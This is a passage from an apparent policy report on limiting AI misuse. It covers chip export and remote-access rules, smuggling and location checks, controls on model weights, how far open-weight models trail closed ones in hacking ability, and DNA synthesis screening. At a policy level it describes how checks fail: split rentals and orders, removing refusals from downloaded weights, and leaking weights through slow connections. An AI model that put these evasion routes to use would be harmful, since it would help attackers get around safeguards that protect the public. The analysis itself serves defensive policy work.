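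The proposed rule had four main parts. Cloud companies would have to run a written programme for identifying foreign customers, recording details such as names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses, and verifying who owned a customer company. They would have to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same, and to report large training runs by foreigners. The department could also order them to refuse or restrict particular foreign customers, or customers from a particular country.

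Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity programme had no size threshold, so a foreigner renting one small server for a few dollars a month would have had to prove their identity. That is a heavy burden on someone who only wants to host a website. But hackers also rent small servers, so this part of the proposal was better suited to countering misuse than a check limited to very large training runs.

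Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost, especially for small providers, and warned that foreign customers would move to competitors outside the United States. Some commenters found the definition of a reportable model too vague for cloud companies to apply, since they often can't tell what a customer is training. Privacy advocates pointed out that a cloud company can't identify its foreign customers without checking everyone, so the rule would also end anonymous hosting for Americans.

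Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training runs. Trump's own 2021 order still supports the identity checks, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, is much weaker. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the department voluntarily. A company could therefore choose not to report misuse in order to protect its customers' privacy or its revenue.

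### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can avoid the limits on buying advanced chips by renting them abroad. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, apparently without breaking any American rule. Congress does not appear to have enacted the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such rentals under export controls.

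The Commerce Department found another way, by controlling the delivery of chips to data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to some data centres. An exporter needs one if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre abroad takes on such a customer after it has the chips, the change of use counts as a transfer and the operator needs a licence.

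According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That threshold equals the performance of roughly 760 H100 chips. The Indonesian arrangement was about seven times as large, so it would now need a licence.

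To comply, exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. They cannot protect themselves by avoiding questions, because "knowledge" under the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate ignorance.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian data centre may therefore have to wait for a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian, while an American-owned competitor in the same country does not.

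Several gaps remain:

- A Chinese company could rent 700 H100 chips from each of five unrelated operators. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, but these would not be linked. Training one model across five separate sites is slow and difficult, though running copies of a finished model at each site is easy.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt. A data centre may have trouble telling whether a customer that claims the exemption is also training a chatbot.
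- An American company that installs chips in Virginia has exported nothing, so the rule does not obviously stop it from renting them to a Chinese customer.

Officials consider each application separately, so the rule does not ban the rentals it covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already introduced case-by-case review in January for sales of some chips to China, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. It would make sense to be stricter about sales, because approving a sale gives up control that an approved rental would keep.

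Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. It is too early to tell how many will apply and how many will drop the customers. Morrison Foerster also says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, so some operators may dispute that they ever needed a licence.

### Smuggled chips

A company that smuggles chips into China avoids both the sales controls and the checks on renters. In the best-known estimate, published in 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to work from scattered reports of individual deals and guess how many went unreported.

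Prosecutions give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Cases like this show that large-scale smuggling happens, but nobody knows what share of it investigators find.

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were smuggled to China. The admission matters mainly because it comes from the seller, and it does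 not narrow the range of estimates.

According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) summarises his defence as a claim that Nvidia did not knowingly sell advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China. Even if this is true, it may show a weakness in the checks, because a smuggler's main task is to hide the diversion from the seller.

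*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia requires neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to say who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia cannot identify a false customer from a list that the neocloud writes itself, but unlike any single cloud company, it can look for the same name across many neoclouds' lists. Nvidia may also want the lists for commercial reasons, because they give a dominant supplier a great deal of information about its customers' businesses.

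### Checking where a chip is

Location verification tests whether a chip is where the buyer said it would be. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

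The method depends on knowing which chip replied. If each chip signs its replies with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, a computer in Singapore cannot answer for a chip in Shenzhen without relaying the message to it, which takes too long. A smuggler who extracted the key could cheat the test. Someone could also disconnect the chip. A missing reply is suspicious, but the chip may just be broken, so somebody may have to inspect it in person.

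On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). To locate chips, the software combines the timing of signals with data from the servers, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not one Singapore warehouse from another or from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia.

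Congress may make such checks compulsory. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December.

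Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March lists "periodic" inspections as one acceptable way to secure chips but does not require them to be unannounced. An operator who knew the date could bring missing chips back, or borrow others, before the inspector arrived. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose its first requirements.

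Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip. The chips in the Indonesian arrangement, for example, were where they were supposed to be. Location checks help against smuggling, but a government that also wants to prevent forbidden renting needs identity checks too.

### Misuse that needs few chips

Most of the misuse described so far required attackers to have very little computing power of their own. The hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude on Anthropic's computers, and a cloud company would have seen nothing unusual. A criminal can also run many large open-weight models on a single server with eight H100 chips, which is about 1% of the threshold in the November rule. If one such server could run 50 hacking agents at once, a Chinese company could run about 4,700 agents and stay under the threshold. The rule would not limit the number of agents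 run by a gang based in a country that is not on its list.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that need little computing power already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or make hacking easier. They leave these risks to other safeguards because lowering the threshold to catch such models would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry.

The checks matter more for an organisation that wants to train a powerful model without safeguards or run one at very large scale. An intelligence service that Anthropic has banned might do either. New dangerous abilities are also likely to appear first in large training runs, so reporting these runs could give a government warning before the model exists. But if the model is meant for military or intelligence work, the checks do more to restrict a rival state than to prevent the fraud and extortion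 that make up much of everyday misuse.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of these models over time. Suppose a certain level of hacking skill takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds every year. A cluster of 760 H100 chips, running at 40% of its top speed, would need more than ten years to train such a model now. Three years from now, the same cluster would need less than five months. Distillation could shorten the training time further for a company that can get enough answers from a stronger model.

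Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. They also noted that society may get better at coping with a given level of ability, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. If defenders use the three years to repair their software, the cheaper model may find fewer flaws to exploit. If they do not, the government would have to cut the threshold to about a twenty-seventh of its original level to cover the same model, and would then also be checking universities and ordinary companies.

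## Export controls on model weights, and models anyone can download

A cloud company can monitor a training run, but the customer can then copy the resulting weights to other computers. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control where such weights could go. The Trump administration abandoned the attempt four months later.

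### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) dealt mainly with chip sales, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List. The new entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to perform that many operations.

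An exporter would need a licence to send controlled weights to any other country. BIS would normally refuse if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Poland, a NATO ally, was not among them, so a Polish bank would face the same presumption of refusal as a Chinese one.

Companies from the listed places did not need a licence if they kept the weights out of Macau and countries under an American arms embargo and stored them in a facility that met BIS's security conditions. An American developer could therefore run its model in its own secure data centre in Warsaw but could not give a Polish customer the weights. The control also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled American chips.

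The rule was milder in two ways than the June 2026 order against Anthropic. It let approved data centres offer models to customers over the internet, and it exempted permanent employees of companies based in the listed places, so a foreign engineer at an American developer could keep working with the weights.

The rule did not control open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* points out, and it expressly left developers free to publish their weights. A developer that could not send its model to a Polish bank could still post it online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download it. The exemption is consistent with American export law, which generally does not control published information, and nobody can run a licence check on an anonymous download. But it meant that the rule restricted only developers who already wanted to keep their weights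 private.

Open-weight models also raised the threshold for controlling closed ones. BIS did not control a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting weights when anyone can download a model that is as good. Each stronger open-weight model could therefore reduce the number of closed models the rule covered. Even if the rule had worked perfectly, it would have kept a given ability from spreading only until an open-weight model had the same ability.

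### After the withdrawal

BIS had given companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier partners. No company ever had to apply for a licence for weights under the rule or meet its security conditions.

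The department promised a replacement, but no general control on weights appears to have followed. Its 2026 rules on sales to China and on remote access cover chips. For models, HSF Kramer finds that BIS has turned to "is informed" letters, and it describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. An American developer that wants to share weights with a foreign partner still has to check the Entity List and the rules on military use. Beyond those checks, it may not know that the government objects until it receives a letter.

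### The threshold and the Claude models of 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the statement to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the count includes training after the first, largest stage. If BIS had kept its rule, most of the year's Claude models would have been exempt.

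Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, pointed out that the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may be exceptions because they may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the threshold would have covered the two models that most worried the government. But the rule's second test might have exempted them within months, because by November anyone could download a model that matched Fable 5.1 on a general index of abilities.

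The number of operations has become a weaker guide to ability, partly because developers improve models so much after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of that stage. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, can produce gains like these.

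Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently, so the recommendation is not purely self-serving. If the operations needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of progress.

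McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do. A test of abilities would match the danger more closely but is harder to use in an export rule. An exporter can look up the number of operations in its own records before it ships anything. The result of a hacking test depends on who runs it, how long they try and what tools they give the model. BIS would have to specify the test and keep it up to date for companies to know whether they needed a licence.

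### What a thief gets with the weights

Someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5.1 could train away its refusals and use it for hacking. The developer could not screen the thief's requests with classifiers, log them, or stop them by closing an account. Every other control on a closed model therefore depends on keeping its weights secure.

A licence requirement does not protect model weights from thieves, who would ignore it. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions were more useful against theft. They required a facility to keep the weights on devices that it shared with no other organisation, screen staff for past work with Chinese government, military or intelligence bodies, and watch for employees who might leak the weights.

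The rule also required limits on how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and each takes up one byte, making the file one terabyte. A connection that carries about 63 kilobytes a second could leak the whole file in six months. Under the rule, a connection this fast could offer only a narrow service, such as answering prompts. A popular chatbot sends out text much faster than that, so a speed limit alone cannot protect its weights, but a thief who can only send prompts cannot simply copy the file.

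These conditions came with permission to hold weights abroad. A developer that kept its model in Virginia exported nothing, so the licence requirement gave it no new reason to protect the weights, even though a foreign intelligence service could try to steal them there too. Even if the rule had survived, protection against theft in the United States would have depended on other laws and the developer's own precautions.

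### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model gets everything a thief would get by stealing a closed model's weights. This is the strongest objection to the controls in this report. If a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can download an equally capable model the same day, the identity check inconveniences honest customers without protecting anyone.

Measurements put the best open-weight models months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, this method put the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

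The gap in hacking ability may be longer. In October the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was about level with the top closed models from six to seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Barry identifies that model as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so this figure may already be out of date.

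The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested Kimi on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they did about equally well on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest. Just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these tests.

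It is harder to tell whether the gap is shrinking. AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and believes it has held roughly steady since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. For example, if the leading models have nearly all reached the top of an old test, they will look closer together than they are.

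Hardware is a modest obstacle to using these models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. That would fill the memory of 19 H100 chips. A teenager is unlikely to own that many, but a criminal gang could rent three eight-chip servers.

### When attackers can switch models

An identity check is worth less when attackers can turn to an open-weight model. In the first invented example, which had five attackers among a thousand senders, each attacker who got help did 100 units of damage, and checking identities raised the net gain from 495 to 799. Now suppose that an attacker who fails the check can still do 80 units of damage with an open-weight model, so that refusing him prevents only 20. Answering everyone now gains 895 compared with refusing everyone, and checking identities gains 879, so the check does slightly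 more harm than good.

Honest users can switch to the open-weight model too. If it also gives them 80% of the benefit, the gains become 99 for answering everyone and about 160 for checking identities, so the check is worthwhile again. The result depends on who switches more easily. In computer security, attackers probably switch more readily than the honest people a check turns away. An extortionist has no rules against using a Chinese model, while a bank's security team may have such rules or no staff to run one.

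These controls are therefore most useful for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. If an open-weight model such as Kimi can perform an attack just as well, a developer that keeps blocking help with it mainly inconveniences its own customers. Developers should loosen safeguards as open-weight models catch up, provided they test whether those models give comparable help.

### What a delay of months is worth

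A closed model's lead over open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find the flaws in their systems, then repair half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. About a third of the flaws would remain after 93 days and a tenth after 200, so the extra three and a half months would be very valuable. A hospital that cannot update a scanner until its manufacturer approves the change would gain much less from the extra time.

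Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to its source code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, an Epoch AI report, describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack would have needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

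This was a controlled test, but it shows that defenders have to deliver repairs quickly as well as find flaws first. It would help if developers kept changes that reveal a flaw private until the update was ready. If a company takes a month to install updates, an attacker with an open-weight model has a month to use each published fix against it.

Defenders also have limited staff. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain during "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws that came to light that month. He thinks this looks like the system working, because more people and money are going into repairs, but he expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. A delay of three to seven months is too short to repair everything, but it gives organisations time to start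 with the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models have large benefits. An organisation can adapt one to its own work and run it privately, so a hospital need not send patient records to an American company. Researchers, including those working on safety, can study a model's inner workings without the developer's permission. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model when Claude refused to help it respond to an attack. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from foreign companies, but it could not affect open-weight models they had already downloaded.

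Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a review of the company's launch post, cites Moonshot's example of teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review. These teams may be too small to pass Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks, or may be in countries the programmes exclude. The argument is strong for ordinary security work but weaker for abilities that could kill many people, since the harm from one attacker with a biological weapon could outweigh the benefit to a great many honest users.

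An American ban on publishing weights would accomplish little at present. Kimi is about three months ahead of Ergo by Raschka's measure, so attackers would keep using the better Chinese model. The ban would deprive American companies of a domestic alternative and leave more of the world's users dependent on Chinese developers. It would make more sense if China adopted a similar limit, or if an American developer were about to publish a model well ahead of every other open one.

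### Removing data, testing and staged release

Developers can make an open-weight model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot found that its model's hacking skills came from security material in its general training data and from security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it published but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without the security data on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving them the source code and a short hint and asking them to take control of the program. The version trained with the security data succeeded in 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the published version.

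Removing the security data doubled the model's failures, but it could still do four tasks in five. Finding and exploiting software flaws takes the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at programming. Someone with the weights could also train the model on security data again. The method may work better in biology, where some dangerous tasks depend on specific facts that a developer can leave out, but an attacker could add those back too.

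Moonshot says it does not want its open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability. Based on an internal benchmark, it says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's results place Kimi level with a model from June, which is consistent with that claim. A three-month rule is a reasonable commitment, but how much it helps depends on whether defenders could use the closed models in the meantime.

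Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models because the release can't be undone. A developer of a closed model can tighten its filters after discovering a problem, as Anthropic did in June. Testers of an open model should assume that somebody will remove its refusals, so they should remove them first and measure what the model can then do. AISI published its results on Kimi on 8 December, more than a month after the weights became available to download, so the results could warn defenders but not affect the release. The American framework for testing models before release would not have helped, because it excludes open-weight models.

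In a staged release, the developer offers the model through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model through the company's service on 23 October and noted Moonshot's promise to publish the weights by 4 November, which Moonshot kept. Twelve days is enough to notice an obvious problem, but not to repair much software. Outsiders also cannot test how easily the model's refusals can be removed while they can reach it only through Moonshot's service. It would be better to give independent testers the weights at the start and everyone else several months later.

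A developer that delays release longer may lose customers to competitors that publish sooner. Unless the leading open-weight developers all agree to wait, or their governments require it, the most cautious ones will mostly lose business while attackers download another developer's model.

### Answers as controlled technical data

Besides the Commerce Department's rules on technology, the State Department's arms export rules might apply to what a model writes. The arms rules control "technical data", roughly the information required to design, make, use or repair a listed weapon. They exclude information that is already public and general principles commonly taught in schools.

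For example, a customer in Brazil might ask a model to design a rocket nozzle for a missile. If the answer repeats a textbook, the developer probably doesn't need a licence to send it. If the model works out unpublished dimensions and materials, the answer could be technical data, and the developer may have exported it without a licence. The definition of technical data depends on what the information is for, so it can cover an answer that no engineer wrote. The law is less clear about an answer that combines published facts into an unpublished design.

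A control on answers would be much narrower than the June order but hard to apply. Export specialists can take weeks to classify one document, whereas a filter has to classify each answer in moments, usually without knowing the reader's nationality. Developers could apply the control to a few subjects, such as missiles and nuclear weapons, by blocking detailed designs for everyone except verified customers. Without clear government guidance on which information is controlled, they would have to block a good deal of ordinary engineering to be safe.

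Such a control would also do little about open-weight models. If the Brazilian customer runs Kimi on a computer in São Paulo, the answer never crosses a border, and there is no exporter to apply for a licence.

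## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from an open-weight model still has to turn it into a pathogen or a toxin. That often takes DNA with a particular sequence, which customers usually order through the website of a supplier that builds the molecule and ships it. Many suppliers check the sequence, the customer, and whether a foreign order needs an export licence. These checks apply whichever model the customer consulted, so they still work when the biology filters on a model like Fable 5 are missing or have failed.

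Screening of synthetic DNA orders is older than today's AI models. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace it to 2002 in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. That year, scientists in New York reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped him make the order as harmless as possible. Since 2009 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of suppliers, has had a common screening procedure.

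### An order, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory that develops vaccines orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and with a larger public collection of known sequences. It also compares the protein the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. Most orders match nothing dangerous, but this one matches a regulated virus, so the software flags it.

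The supplier also checks the buyer. Under the IGSC's original procedure, every customer gives an institution, a delivery address, a phone number and an email address, and the supplier looks for the customer's name on government lists. If a sequence is flagged, the supplier checks more strictly whether the laboratory has a legitimate use for it. American guidance from 2023 lists warning signs, such as a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job, or unusual payment or shipping arrangements.

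A human expert then reviews the flagged order and accepts it, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Under the guidance, a supplier that can't resolve its concerns should contact the FBI. IGSC members keep their screening records for at least eight years, so investigators can trace an old order.

If the laboratory is in Brazil, an American supplier may also need an export licence, because the Commerce Control List includes some genetic material from listed pathogens. The rules on deemed exports can apply to a foreign researcher inside the United States. Export law fits this case much better than it fitted Fable 5, because a parcel of DNA is a physical item that crosses a border. Export law also gives suppliers a reason to screen. The IGSC points out that no American law requires screening, but a supplier can be liable for sending a controlled sequence to someone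 not authorised to have it.

Export controls rely on lists. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn that these controls were not designed around the risks of DNA synthesis, and that suppliers may have to follow two poorly matched sets of rules.

Human review is the expensive part of screening. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics said it would catch less, and the suppliers withdrew the proposal within months. The pressure to cut costs remains, because DNA keeps getting cheaper and experts' time does not. One response is SecureDNA, a free system that automates the sequence check. It encrypts both the order and the database, so customers' designs can stay private and nobody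 can use the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences.

### The American rules

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010 and left it voluntary. In 2024, under President Biden's AI order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. It was the first to tie screening to research funding, as researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared they were following it. The White House presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI.

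A draft of the framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism. After complaints, the final version narrowed this to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. A dangerous virus also has genes that are harmless by themselves, so the narrower definition spares many honest researchers a review. Anthropic made the opposite choice when it gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin.

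The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and to look for ways to extend screening beyond federally funded research. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) welcomed the order's call for proposals to Congress, since officials had limited authority over privately funded buyers.

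The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main duties. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The 2024 framework would have set the threshold at 200 nucleotides and lowered it to 50 in October 2026.

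The biggest improvement is that suppliers no longer just vouch for themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), NIST will set the standards and test suppliers with simulated attacks, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

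The policy takes full effect in October 2027, if NIST is ready. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verification but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding, according to a Chinese news report citing the journal Science (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

The policy's main weakness is that it applies only to people who take federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. More importantly, a would-be attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy will affect him only if suppliers also screen customers without federal funding. Many probably will, because federally funded researchers are a large part of the American market and running two ordering systems is inconvenient. But NTI points out that suppliers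 are not required to do so, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

### Congress and other countries

Congress could close this gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Mehta and Hopkins describe as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bill. Major American suppliers support a law that covers the whole market, partly because companies that screen orders now compete with companies that don't. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

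Neither bill had passed when NTI wrote in mid-November. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in the session that starts in January 2027. Its proposal would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, so suppliers might not have to comply until 2028. At the state level, a 2022 California law covers purchasing by the state's public universities, and legislators in California and New York have proposed wider requirements.

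Other governments are at a similar stage. The United Kingdom published detailed, voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require every company that sells synthetic DNA there to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China and India have no national screening policy, although some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and say they follow its procedure.

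An American law could affect foreign suppliers, who would have to follow it to sell to American customers. The United States buys about 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think its rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. Their estimate is for rules that cover the whole American market, which the November policy does not.

### How many suppliers screen

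*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The figure somewhat overstates the problem, because some suppliers may screen without advertising it, and the big companies that do screen fill far more orders than a typical small supplier. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that skip screening can also charge less and deliver faster, so they may attract customers who would rather avoid questions.

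Suppliers that do screen can fail too. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered from 38 suppliers, including IGSC members, and 36 shipped DNA fragments that would have been enough to reconstruct the genome of a pandemic influenza virus. The buyer would still have needed considerable skill to make a virus from them. But the result is strong evidence that neither the sequence checks nor the customer checks were working well, since even a brief investigation should have raised doubts about the buyer.

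The test also exposed a problem that banks and AI companies share. When a customer splits an order among several suppliers, each supplier sees only its own part. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse to look for related orders from different suppliers, but the industry still has nothing like it at full scale. The November policy should help, because screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, who can compare them. But the authorities will not receive reports of orders that no screener flags.

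*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen, for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers would let an order through. The last goal matters because an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would have almost no chance of being caught. If he had to choose a supplier blindly, and 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, he would have a 72% chance of being caught on his first order.

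The new public list of approved suppliers makes it harder to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen orders. Researchers need the list to know where they may buy, but anyone can use it to see which suppliers have not been approved. An unlisted supplier may still screen, so an attacker who ordered from one would be taking a risk. A screening law that covered every supplier would largely remove the problem.

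### AI-designed proteins

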